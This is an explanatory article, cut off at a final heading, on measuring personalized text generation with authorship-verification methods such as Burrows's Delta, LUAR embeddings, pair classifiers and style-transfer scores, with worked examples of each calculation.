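# Measuring personalized text generation with authorship verification

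## What is being measured, and why authorship methods were brought in

Personalized text generation uses a language model to produce text fitted to one user. Usually the aim is text that the user could have written, such as an email in her own voice or a product review that reads like her earlier ones. Developers need to know how well a system does this, but they rarely have access to a reader who knows the user's writing well. Since 2023, some researchers have therefore used a tool from authorship verification, the discipline of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. They compare the model's text with something the user wrote and compute a score for how much the two look like one author's work. They interpret a high score as a sign of good imitation. It is unclear whether this interpretation is right, because the tools were built to tell human writers apart.

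### The task

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) gave the task a form that later work has largely kept. LaMP is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method. Each item has an input x, a target output y, and a profile of the user's past inputs and outputs. The model receives x with either the whole profile or the few entries that a search step selects as most relevant, and tries to produce y. In the headline-generation task, for instance, x is a news article, the profile holds the journalist's earlier articles with their headlines, and y is the headline the journalist gave x. The journalist is the target author, and the journalist's headline is the reference text.

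Three of LaMP's seven tasks are classification, such as predicting how many stars a reviewer gave. In the other four, the model writes headlines, paper titles, email subject lines and paraphrased tweets, which are too short to show much of anyone's style. Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *LongLaMP*, built a counterpart with longer texts, using emails, scientific abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. For an abstract, the model gets the paper's title, some keywords and the researcher's earlier papers. Kumar and colleagues state the goal as maximising the similarity between the model's output and what the user expects, but this goal does not specify what kind of similarity matters.

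### Style, content and preference

At least three kinds could matter, and a score may respond to any of them.

One thing being measured is writing style, or how a person writes regardless of subject. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) had a model write a style profile from four of a researcher's abstracts, then checked it against a fifth. The profile predicted sentences of about 24 words (the actual average was 25.5) and the transition "In this paper".

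Another aspect of personalization is typical content, meaning the subjects, facts and opinions that recur in someone's writing. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models*, give the example of a review that mentions how much the user's two-year-old daughter likes a toy. This detail is personal, but it would be irrelevant in a book review.

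Personalization can also be measured by what the user prefers to receive. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that an expert and a beginner who ask the same question may want different answers. Neither necessarily wants an answer in their own voice. Work on personalized alignment, which tries to make a model's behaviour fit what an individual user wants, is mostly about such preferences. Xie and colleagues formalise them as a reward r(x, y, u), which scores how well response y to input x satisfies user u, and distinguish this from replicating the user's behaviour. The question-answering benchmark in *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) scores answers only on what the asker wants, without considering how the asker writes. Each question comes with a list of aspects the asker wants covered, and an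 evaluator gives the answer 0 to 2 points on each, as described in *Pathways of Thoughts* (2025).

A person's writing style can easily differ from the style they prefer in an assistant. Someone who writes long, wandering emails may well want an assistant to write short ones. The literature often treats style and preference as the same thing. Salemi and colleagues define the LaMP profile as outputs "produced by or approved by the user", which combines evidence of style, from texts the user produced, with evidence of preference, from texts the user merely approved. *PrefReward* (2026) is about user preferences, but it treats a response that reflects the user's "unique stylistic patterns" as the desired one.

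Human raters treat content, style and usefulness as separate questions. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, asked annotators about each. The agreement ratio was 0.78 for content, 0.64 for style and 0.40 for usefulness. Annotators agreed least about usefulness, which is the closest of the three to preference.

### Word overlap and its limits

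The early benchmarks scored generated text by counting the words it shared with a reference text. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is roughly the share of short word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. LaMP uses ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L for its generation tasks. LongLaMP adds METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and words with the same stem.

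Texts share words mostly because they share a subject. Two strangers reviewing the same toaster will both write "toaster", "bread" and "burnt", while one person reviewing a toaster and a novel may repeat little beyond small words and punctuation. Comparing against a single reference text is also unreliable, because people write inconsistently. Patel and colleagues profiled a researcher who avoided the first person in four abstracts but wrote "we propose" in the fifth.

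Wang and colleagues tested overlap metrics by training four sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to write as particular users and comparing how each metric ranked them. BLEU, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L all placed the model with 770 million parameters below the one with 220 million. This is weak evidence against the metrics, because it assumes that the larger model is the better imitator and the gaps were small (16.77 against 16.83 on ROUGE-L). Their stronger objection is that overlap gives a single score, which cannot separate writing quality from relevance to the topic or fit with the user.

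Jangra and colleagues review earlier research on generated text, which found that overlap also agrees poorly with human judgments. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) lists BLEU as "struggling to capture preferences".

Jangra and colleagues expected little of overlap metrics but found that, on passages of a few hundred words, they identified the right author well above chance. Overlap is also still the default measure. *Less Is Personal* (September 2026) scores its LaMP generation tasks with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. Two months later, Patel and colleagues wrote that overlap metrics "reward shared content but say little about style", but still reported ROUGE and METEOR alongside ratings by a language model.

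### Turning personalization into a question of authorship

Wang and colleagues proposed AuPEL, an evaluation method that scores quality, relevance and personalization separately. They argued that personalization is the hardest of the three to evaluate, because people disagree about whether a text seems tailored or generic, and outsiders are badly placed to judge. So they replaced the question "how personal is this text?" with "did this user write it?", which has a right answer. They assumed a function AA(X, t) that returns yes or no for whether author t wrote text X, and counted a generated text as highly personalized if the function would probably return yes. The function must be sufficiently accurate, they added, and meeting that condition is the main difficulty.

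AuPEL prompts a large language model (LLM) to act as a judge. The judge reads samples of a user's writing and two candidate texts, then picks the candidate the user more likely wrote. Given a user's real text and an imitation by the largest T5 model, it picked the real one about 90% of the time. Trained human annotators, none of whom were the users themselves, did so around 70% of the time. But a judge could do well on this test by recognising which text was machine-written, without recognising the user's style.

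In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues generated two versions of each text with the same model, one from the right user's writing history and one from somebody else's. The judge preferred the version from the right history on personalization in 68.3% of cases and the other in 26.8%, while the two were much closer on quality and relevance. The researchers then kept the history and swapped the topic prompt. The judge preferred the version with the original prompt on relevance 96.4% of the time, as expected, but also on personalization 68.2% of the time, so changing the topic affected personalization judgments about as much as changing the writer. They attribute this to the prompts, which were titles and opening words that carry some of the user's style. The experiment also cannot rule out that the judge mistook familiar subject matter for a familiar author.

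Wang and colleagues call their question author attribution, but a yes-or-no question about one named person is usually called authorship verification. Verification means deciding whether two texts, or two sets of texts, have the same author. Attribution usually means choosing the author of a text from a list of candidates.

Authorship attribution and verification both grew out of stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. The Polish philosopher Wincenty Lutosławski laid out its basics in 1890 and used it to put Plato's dialogues in chronological order. Its best-known success is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's attribution of the twelve disputed Federalist Papers. Forensic linguistics, which applies the study of language to legal evidence, often deals with verification instead, as when analysts compared the Unabomber's manifesto with letters by one suspect, Theodore Kaczynski.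 Because authors have favourite topics, subject matter can be mistaken for style, so experimenters commonly discard nouns, adjectives and verbs and keep the structural words. Practitioners also learned that their methods could be unreliable. In the early 1960s, A. Q. Morton's computer analysis divided the New Testament letters attributed to Paul among six writers, but the same method also divided James Joyce's *Ulysses* among five authors and attributed *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* to none of them.

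### Embeddings, cosine similarity and AUC

Older stylometric methods count features such as function words ("the", "of", "but"). Newer methods use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers train the network on texts whose authors they know, so that texts by the same person get more similar embeddings than texts by different people. LUAR, a widely used model of this kind, was trained on Reddit comments.

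The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so only their directions affect the result, which runs from −1 to 1. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, it is 0.

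*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) computed LUAR similarities for a corpus of blogs, pooling five posts at a time. Posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756 and posts by different bloggers averaged 0.626. A score of 0.6 in that corpus is therefore what one would expect from two different bloggers, and reading it as a percentage would be wrong.

The first requirement is that same-author pairs score higher than different-author pairs. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that this holds for a randomly chosen pair of each kind, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With 2,500 pairs of each kind, Sawant got an AUC of 0.76 from single posts and 0.96 from five posts pooled. With single posts, the different-author pair therefore scores higher in about one comparison in four. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and subtracting 0.2 from all of them would leave it unchanged, so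 a high AUC on human writing doesn't show where machine-written text will fall on the same scale.

### What a valid score would have to do

That gap is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly. Fidelity to a person's style can't be observed directly either, so researchers have to collect indirect evidence that a score measures it. The score should change when the style changes, stay the same when only other things change, and agree with other reasonable measures of fidelity.

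Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, applies this argument to personalization, using the same blogs and generated texts as *PersonalBench*. Sawant treats style fidelity as a different construct from task accuracy or fit with preferences, and argues that when metrics of it disagree, some of them must be measuring something else. That seems right, but the disagreement does not show which ones. Sawant favors LUAR largely because it separates known human authors, which only partly settles whether it measures style fidelity in generated text.

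A valid score must first distinguish between authors, even when the topic does not give them away. It must also work on machine text, where developers need better imitations to score higher. Language models have their own writing habits, and a score that drops whenever those habits appear would penalise good and bad imitations alike.

The score should also agree with human judgments, though it is not obvious whose. Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025) argue in *ExPerT* that only the user can reliably assess text written for that user, and that bringing the same users back for every study is infeasible. Strangers can compare the style of two passages, but they cannot report whether the user would have been happy to send a generated email. Anyone who offers an authorship score as a measure of personalized alignment also needs evidence that it reflects the user's satisfaction.

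Finally, the score must keep working when developers optimise for it. Once they train a model to raise the score, or generate fifty drafts and keep the one that scores highest, they will find the easiest way to raise it, which may have little to do with the author. Jangra and colleagues recall a crude example from earlier work on style transfer, the rewriting of a sentence in another style. A system could inflate its style-accuracy score by returning random sentences already in the target style, ignoring the sentence it had to rewrite.

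## How authorship and style scores are computed

How well a score can meet those conditions depends partly on its inputs and the kind of number it produces. Some methods output a probability that two texts have the same author. If these probabilities are calibrated, about 80% of the pairs that get 0.8 share an author. Other methods output a distance, which is zero when the two texts' measurements are identical and grows as they diverge. Most scores used for personalization are uncalibrated similarities, where a higher value means the texts are more alike but doesn't correspond to a particular probability of shared authorship.

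### Function words and Burrows's Delta

The simplest scores come from counting common words. Sawant measures how often each of 60 function words occurs in the generated text and in the blogger's real posts, then computes the cosine similarity of the two lists of frequencies. A second measure does the same for ten punctuation marks.

Suppose a user has written a text of 1,000 words, and a model has produced two imitations of 500 words each. Here are invented counts for three function words:

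| | "the" | "of" | "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's text (1,000 words) | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Draft A (500 words) | 25 | 15 | 3 |
| Draft B (500 words) | 31 | 15 | 5 |

The user's frequencies per 1,000 words are (50, 30, 10), draft A's are (50, 30, 6) and draft B's are (62, 30, 10). Draft A uses "but" less often than the user does, and draft B uses "the" more often. The cosine similarity with the user's text is 0.998 for A and 0.996 for B. Both scores are close to 1, mostly because everyone who writes English uses "the" far more often than "but".

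Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002, corrects for this by comparing each word with its usual variation. The analyst needs a comparison corpus by many writers, from which to take the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each word's frequency fᵢ. Wang (2026), in *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, a survey of the field, describes the original form as an average of absolute differences between standardised frequencies:

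zᵢ = (fᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Delta(a, b) = (|z₁(a) − z₁(b)| + … + |zₙ(a) − zₙ(b)|) / n

Suppose the comparison writers average 56 uses of "the", 27 of "of" and 8 of "but" per 1,000 words, with standard deviations of 12, 6 and 2. Draft A has 4 too few uses of "but", which is two standard deviations, so its Delta is (0 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 0.67. Draft B has 12 too many uses of "the", which is only one standard deviation, so its Delta is 0.33 and it is now the better imitation.

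A later variant, Cosine Delta, takes the cosine similarity of the z-scores. The user's are (−0.5, 0.5, 1), draft A's are (−0.5, 0.5, −1) and draft B's are (0.5, 0.5, 1), which gives −0.33 for A and 0.67 for B. The gap is wide because the user writes "but" more than most people and draft A has it less than most. According to Wang's survey, experiments on novels in three languages found that newer Delta variants succeed because of this step, which keeps the pattern of a writer's deviations but discards their size. A caricature that doubled all of the user's deviations would therefore score a perfect 1, even though it exaggerates the user's style.

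Delta is a distance with no upper limit, Cosine Delta is a similarity, and neither is a probability. Both depend on the comparison corpus, because a different corpus would change the means and standard deviations.

Scores based on word frequencies need a lot of text. In a resampling study reported by Wang, Maciej Eder put the minimum for reliable attribution of English novels at about 5,000 words and found more than 60% false attributions at 1,000. If a user writes a word ten times per 1,000 words, it should appear once in a 100-word email. If it appears twice or not at all, its measured frequency is 20 or 0 per 1,000 words. Pooling many emails reduces this noise, but the score then describes the system's average output rather than any one email.

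### Distance from an author's own range

Delta takes no account of how much the user varies from text to text. The Mahalanobis distance does, and needs a number of texts by the user to estimate it:

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x lists the features of the generated text and μ their averages in the user's own texts. C is the covariance matrix, which shows how much each feature varies within those texts and which features rise and fall together. With a single feature, M is the number of standard deviations from the user's average. If the user averages 10 for "but", Draft A's frequency of 6 is one standard deviation away when the standard deviation is 4, and four away when it is 1.

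With several features, C also accounts for how they vary together. Suppose "the" and "of" have a correlation of 0.8 in the user's writing, because passages full of nouns need both. A text that is one standard deviation high on both words is at a distance of 1.05 from the average. A text that is one standard deviation high on "the" and one low on "of" is at a distance of 3.16, because the two words rarely move in opposite directions in the user's writing.

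*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used this distance to test how well language models imitate 400 ordinary writers of emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts. The study built a style model for each writer from two large feature sets, LIWC for linguistic and psychological cues and WritePrints for vocabulary and syntax. It then measured how far each generated text was from the style model of the writer it was meant to imitate.

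The squared distance can be converted into a p-value, since it follows a chi-squared distribution if the features are roughly normally distributed in the author's work. *Metre as a stylometric feature in Latin hexameter poetry* (2019) applied the method to a disputed passage of 81 lines, using 16 features of its metre. The p-value is the chance that the author would produce a text at least this unusual, not the chance that the author wrote it. A bland text can lie close to the average of any writer who has few strong habits. One can check for this by comparing the text's distances to several authors' style models, as Wang, Tripto and colleagues did with human texts.

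The texts in that experiment averaged a few hundred words, so each feature count was noisy. The email writers also had only about 26 training texts each, while WritePrints alone has a few hundred features. With fewer texts than features, C has no inverse, so the analyst has to simplify it.

### LUAR

Neural embeddings spare the analyst the choice of features, although it is then hard to know which features count. To train LUAR, Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, used comments by a million Reddit users who had each posted at least 100. Each training example is a collection of 1 to 16 consecutive comments by one user, and about nine collections in ten have nine or more. The network processes a collection in four steps:

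1. Cut a random excerpt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each comment.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector of 768 numbers with SBERT, an existing network for representing the meaning of sentences.
3. Adjust each vector in the light of the others (self-attention), then keep the largest value that any of them has in each position (max pooling).
4. Convert the result into a single vector of 512 numbers.

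Each round of training uses 256 collections, two from each of 128 users. A collection therefore has one partner by the same user and 254 rivals by other people. Let zᵢ be the vector of collection i, scaled to length 1, so that zᵢ · zⱼ is the cosine similarity of i and j. Training adjusts all the network's parameters, including SBERT's, to maximise

Σᵢ (1 / |P(i)|) Σⱼ log( exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ) )

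P(i) is the set of other collections by the same user, and |P(i)| is their number. The sum over j covers P(i), and the sum over k covers every collection except i. The fraction approaches 1 when i is much more similar to its partner than to any rival. This is a contrastive loss, so called because it rewards contrast between matching and non-matching pairs. (Strictly, a loss is something to minimise, and one gets it here by putting a minus sign in front.)

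The constant τ, or temperature, is 0.01, which makes the fraction very sensitive to close rivals. If the partner has a similarity of 0.80 and a rival has 0.75, the partner's term is about 148 (e⁵) times as large as the rival's. If the rival has 0.79, the partner's term is only 2.7 times as large. Training therefore changes the network mostly in response to rivals whose similarity is close to the partner's.

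Only differences between similarities affect this objective, so training does not give a similarity of 0.7 a fixed meaning. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) likewise note in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* that the vectors themselves are meaningful only in relation to other vectors. The training also never compares a person's writing with an imitation of it.

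To score a personalization system, an evaluator feeds some of the user's texts into LUAR as one collection and some generated texts as another, then takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Sawant combined five posts at a time in this way. This differs from scoring texts one at a time and averaging, because LUAR's self-attention and max pooling act on the whole collection. An evaluator can also compare a single generated text with a vector for many of the author's texts. *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization* (Liu, Agarwal and May, 2024) does this when it uses LUAR as a training reward. Scores from the two set-ups aren't interchangeable, so a ceiling or floor from one doesn't apply to the other.

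Rivera Soto and colleagues used the similarities only to rank candidate authors, which doesn't require a threshold. Using LUAR to decide whether two texts have the same author requires choosing a threshold, based on pairs of texts whose authorship is known.

LUAR accepts a single short text, but its developers normally tested it with 16 comments or reviews per author. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues argue that a writer's style shows only when there is enough text. For instance, one sentence is unlikely to contain several numbers, so it gives little evidence of whether its author prefers digits or words. The paragraphs of a single long document can also be treated as a collection of separate texts.

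*Layered Insights* (Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025) changes the last stage of LUAR, which uses only the output of the final layer of its language network. The modified version makes a separate vector from each of the six layers and from the initial word representations, then combines the seven cosine similarities. Its scores are on yet another scale.

### Embeddings that try to ignore topic

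LUAR's training objective does not separate style from subject matter. Two random Reddit users mostly write about different things, so topic helps the model match texts by the same author. *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024), a study of characters' speech in novels, describes LUAR as encoding both content and style.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to make topic less useful by choosing the comparisons differently. Each training example is a triplet with an anchor text, another text by the same Reddit user and a text by someone else. According to *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (2025), the model is a RoBERTa network with 124 million parameters, against LUAR's 82 million, and its training used a triplet loss. In its usual form that is

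max(0, d(anchor, same author) − d(anchor, other author) + m)

where d is a distance between embeddings. The loss is zero once the other author's text is farther from the anchor than the same author's text by at least the margin m.

The important choice is where the other author's text comes from. As Wang recounts, Wegmann and colleagues tried drawing it from anywhere on Reddit, from the same domain or from the same conversation. Two people in the same thread about a football match will both mention the quarterback, so that word doesn't distinguish them, but a habit of writing in lower case still does. Using the same conversation controls for content only partly, because people can play different parts in a conversation, such as asking for help and giving it, and someone who steers every thread towards the same grievance remains recognisable by content. Later papers use this model under several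 names, including Style Embeddings, CISR and STEL.

StyleDistance (2025) uses generated pairs of sentences that have the same meaning but differ in one stylistic feature, such as formality or the use of contractions. According to Wang, these are arranged in triplets of an anchor, a right answer and a wrong answer. The wrong answer differs from the anchor in style but shares content with one of the other two texts. For example, if the anchor is "I can't come tonight", the right answer might be "She won't like the soup", which also uses a contraction, and the wrong answer "I cannot come tonight". A network that matched on meaning would pick the wrong answer. StyleDistance mixes these synthetic examples with natural ones.

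This controls topic much more tightly than a shared conversation does, but the synthetic part can teach only the features someone listed. It also changes what "style" means. Wang points out that a representation can be good at detecting formality without being good at identifying authors, and the reverse. Both matter for personalization, since the aim is to match the user's own level of formality as well as habits that nobody thought to list.

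Researchers have also adopted the old stylometric practice of discarding content words. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues trained versions of LUAR after blanking out all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which make up nearly half of all tokens. They doubt that anyone can completely remove a text's content while keeping its style. Another method in Wang's survey starts from a machine paraphrase of the text. A frozen network supplies the paraphrase's meaning, and a second network must supply the remaining information needed to reconstruct the original. That remaining information should be mostly style.

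The Wegmann model and StyleDistance can embed a single sentence. For an author with several texts, a common method is to average the embeddings, as in *TinyStyler* (2024), which rewrites text in a given author's style. Averaging reduces the noise of single sentences but may lose habits that show only across texts, such as always opening the same way. The score is again usually uncalibrated cosine similarity.

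### Classifiers for pairs of texts

A trained pair classifier takes two texts and outputs a verdict on whether they share an author. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, review several. In a simple one, by Weerasinghe and Greenstadt, the program measures the same features in both texts and subtracts one list from the other, ignoring signs. For the user's text and draft A above, that gives (0, 0, 4), and for draft B (12, 0, 0). The real feature set is much larger, with character sequences of up to six characters, 179 common words and sequences of parts of speech. A logistic regression then converts the differences d₁ to dₙ into a probability:

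p(same author) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)))

The constant b and the weights w come from training on pairs of texts known to be by the same author or by different authors. A feature gets a strongly negative weight if it varies a lot between authors but hardly at all within one author's writing.

Neural classifiers learn their own features. AdHominem, which won a 2020 verification competition, processes both texts with the same network, building up from characters to words, sentences and whole documents, and then applies a learned measure of how similar the two results are. Wang, Tripto and colleagues instead fine-tuned two general-purpose language models, Longformer and ModernBERT, on each of their four collections of writing. These classifiers return 1 for "same author" and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared each generated text with the human text it was meant to reproduce in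 the author's style, and reported the percentage of 1s, averaged over the two models. A near miss and a poor imitation both count as 0, so the percentage can stay the same while a system improves.

These classifiers can handle texts of a few hundred words, but they need many labelled pairs. Wang, Tripto and colleagues also trained and tested on different texts by the same authors, so a developer with new users would probably have to retrain. Even a true probability depends on the share of training pairs written by the same author. If that share is half, the classifier's probabilities will be based on the assumption that half of later pairs share an author too.

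The impostors method compares a disputed text with writing by the candidate author and by other people, the impostors. In each round, the program picks a random subset of features and checks whether the disputed text is closer to the candidate's writing than to any impostor's. If it consistently is, the program concludes that the candidate wrote the text. Nini and colleagues cite work in which the method succeeded with texts as short as 500 words, but they stress that the impostor texts should be of the same genre. The share of rounds in which the candidate's writing is closest lies between 0 and 1, so it is easily mistaken for a probability.

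### Likelihood ratios from grammar

Nini and colleagues propose a method called LambdaG, based on the idea that people store frequent word sequences as habits, and that these habits differ from person to person. The program first replaces most content words with their parts of speech, so that "She fed the old dog" becomes "She VERB the ADJECTIVE NOUN". It leaves function words and punctuation unchanged.

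From the candidate's sentences it then builds a grammar model, G, which gives the probability of each token after up to nine preceding tokens in the sentence. Smoothing gives sequences that the candidate never wrote a small probability instead of zero. The program also builds 100 reference models, G₁ to G₁₀₀, each from a random sample of other people's sentences. Each sample has as many sentences as the candidate's, so that neither side gains from having more data. Every token t in the disputed text then gets the score

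λ(t) = (1/100) Σⱼ log( P(t | preceding tokens; G) / P(t | preceding tokens; Gⱼ) )

If the candidate's model gives "as" a probability of 0.6 after "as well" and the reference models all give it 0.3, that token adds log 2, or 0.69, to the text's score. A token that is half as likely under the candidate's model as under the reference models subtracts the same amount. Because the score is the sum over all tokens, an analyst can colour each word by its contribution, which is impossible with a LUAR similarity.

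The total is an uncalibrated log-likelihood ratio that tends to grow with the length of the text, so raw totals for a long email and a short one aren't directly comparable. Nini and colleagues calibrate it with a logistic regression on pairs whose authorship is known. The calibrated figure shows how much more probable the evidence is if the candidate wrote the text than if someone else did. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability that the candidate wrote the text to 91% if the prior odds were even, but to only 9% if they were 1 to 100. LambdaG needs enough of the candidate's sentences to identify habitual sequences, which a handful of short emails may not provide.

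Calibrated ratios and classifier probabilities lose their literal meaning on generated text. The evaluator already knows that the user didn't write the text, so an output of 0.8 can't mean an 80% chance that she did. The calibration applies to pairs of human texts. For an imitation, the output is a similarity score, though its scale is better understood than that of other similarity scores.

### Toward, away and confusion

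In authorship style transfer, a system rewrites a source author's text in the style of a target author while keeping its meaning. Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer*, introduced scores that measure how far the rewrite moves from the source author's style toward the target author's. They tested every pairing of 15 source and 15 target authors from Reddit, with 16 posts per author totaling about 500 tokens. That was too little text to train a classifier for each author, so they used embeddings, mainly from LUAR.

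They measure both movement away from the source and movement toward the target because one does not imply the other. Many points in the embedding space are equally far from the target, and some of them are much closer to the source than others.

Liu and colleagues give the formulas. Let s, t and o be the embeddings of the source author's texts, the target author's texts and the rewritten output. The similarity is based on the angle between two vectors:

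sim(u, v) = 1 − arccos(cos(u, v)) / π

Vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.5 on this scale, where cosine similarity would be 0. The scores for one pair of authors are

away = (1 − max(sim(o, s), sim(t, s))) / (1 − sim(t, s))

toward = max(sim(o, t) − sim(s, t), 0) / (1 − sim(s, t))

confusion = 1 if sim(o, t) > sim(o, s), otherwise 0

and the published figures are averages over all pairs. (Liu and colleagues print the labels "toward" and "away" the other way round, but their description in words fits the labels here.) An unchanged text scores 0 on all three. Away reaches its maximum of 1 when the output is as far from the source as the target is, and toward reaches 1 only when the output's embedding points the same way as the target's.

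Suppose the source and target have a similarity of 0.70. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.80 to the source and 0.76 to the target scores 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 for away and 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20 for toward. Its confusion score is 0 because it is still closer to the source. A bland paraphrase with a similarity of 0.66 to the source and 0.68 to the target scores 1 for away, but 0 for toward because it is less similar to the target than the original text was. Its confusion score is still 1 because it is closer to the target than to the source. A system can therefore get a high confusion score just by erasing the source author's style.

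Both papers combine the scores by taking the geometric mean of toward and away, then the geometric mean of that result and a measure of how well the rewrite keeps the meaning. With a meaning score of 0.85, the first rewrite gets 0.56 and the bland paraphrase gets 0, because a geometric mean is zero whenever one of its inputs is zero.

Toward and away are shares of a gap, and average confusion is the percentage of pairs in which the output ends up nearer the target. None of them is a probability of authorship. All three need texts as long as the underlying embedding requires, and they miss the differences it misses. Toward and away are also unstable when the two authors write alike. If their similarity is 0.95, the gap is only 0.05, so a random shift of 0.01 is a fifth of it. *TinyStyler* chooses among its candidate outputs with the Wegmann model and evaluates the result with LUAR, to avoid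 using the same embedding for both selection and evaluation.

Most personalized generation starts from a prompt and has no source author. An unpersonalized draft by the same model could serve as the source instead. The toward score would then measure the fraction of the distance between the model's default style and the user's style that personalization has covered.

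## Tests on human writing with known authors

These scores shouldn't be trusted on generated text if they can't be used to match human writing to its known author. Online posts provide many test cases because they carry usernames. In the usual experiment, a program takes some of one person's texts as a query, ranks a large pool of other texts by their similarity to it, and checks where the rest of that person's writing ranks. Recall at 8 is the share of queries for which the right author is among the top eight. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by the right author's position, so first place counts as 1 and tenth as 0.1.

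LUAR does well at this. In tests by Rivera Soto and colleagues, with 16 Reddit comments per query and a pool of more than 100,000 authors, it ranked the right author in the top eight 66% of the time. A vocabulary comparison that gave rare words more weight did so 10% of the time. Five years later, *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on a wide range of style tasks, and LUAR was still the best at retrieving authors. Its MRR averaged 0.78 over four collections, against 0.43 for function-word counts. On a smaller task, it ranked the right author first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

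*STEB* reports an MRR of 0.50 for E5, an embedding model built to match texts by meaning, which is about the same as StyleDistance's. Evidently a model can find many authors from what they write about, so LUAR's success doesn't show that it measures style.

### Style or subject matter

Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues investigated this by removing content from the training texts in one experiment and style from the test texts in another.

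In the first, they tested versions of LUAR that they had trained with either all content words or only the nouns (15–19% of tokens) blanked out. They left the test texts intact. If recognising authors depended on content words, the retrained models should have done much worse, but the drops in performance were mostly small.

A variant of the experiment blanked out the same share of words but chose those most distinctive of each document. With heavier masking, the MRR of the Reddit model fell only from 0.360 to 0.345, and on Amazon reviews it rose slightly, from 0.452 to 0.460. The MRR of a model trained and tested on fan fiction fell much more, from 0.434 to 0.306. Fan fiction is full of character names, and blanking out only proper nouns improved the fan-fiction model on all three collections.

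This shows that a network can learn to recognise authors mostly from what remains when content words are removed, but the ordinary LUAR had those words during training and may work differently. The paraphrasing experiment is better evidence of how the ordinary LUAR works because it used that version. A fine-tuned GPT-2 model reworded every sentence of each query. The researchers kept the eight texts out of sixteen that best preserved their original meaning, and compared LUAR with SBERT, the meaning-based network that LUAR starts from.

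| MRR | LUAR, original | LUAR, paraphrased | SBERT, original | SBERT, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |

After paraphrasing, LUAR lost about 90% of its MRR on Reddit and Amazon and 57% on fan fiction, while SBERT lost 40%, 58% and 18%. Garbled content probably doesn't explain the drop, because an automatic measure of meaning scored the paraphrases in much the same range as sentence pairs that human annotators had accepted as paraphrases. How well a paraphrase kept the meaning also had almost no correlation with how far its author fell in the ranking. LUAR therefore depends heavily on wording, at least on these collections.

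Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues make another claim that seems weaker. They compared versions of LUAR trained on 100,000, one million and five million authors. Versions that were better at finding authors lost more MRR when the text was paraphrased, which they take as a sign that the improvement came partly from greater sensitivity to style. But each version lost about 90% of its MRR, so the larger drops may only reflect higher starting scores.

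In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) changed which texts they compared, without altering the texts themselves. They trained networks on single Reddit comments, with the different levels of topic control described above. The network without topic control had an AUC of 0.79 when the different-author comments came from anywhere in the data, 0.63 when they came from the same forum, and 0.58 when they came from the same conversation. Most of its apparent skill at recognizing authors therefore came from differences in topic. The network trained on same-conversation pairs did worse on the first test but hardly depended on topic, scoring 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69 on the same three tests.

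These results are compatible with those of the paraphrasing experiment, although they look less favourable to authorship embeddings. Wegmann and colleagues used single comments, which contain little evidence of style, while each paraphrased query had eight texts. An evaluator who scores one short email at a time should expect results closer to those for single comments.

### The STEL test

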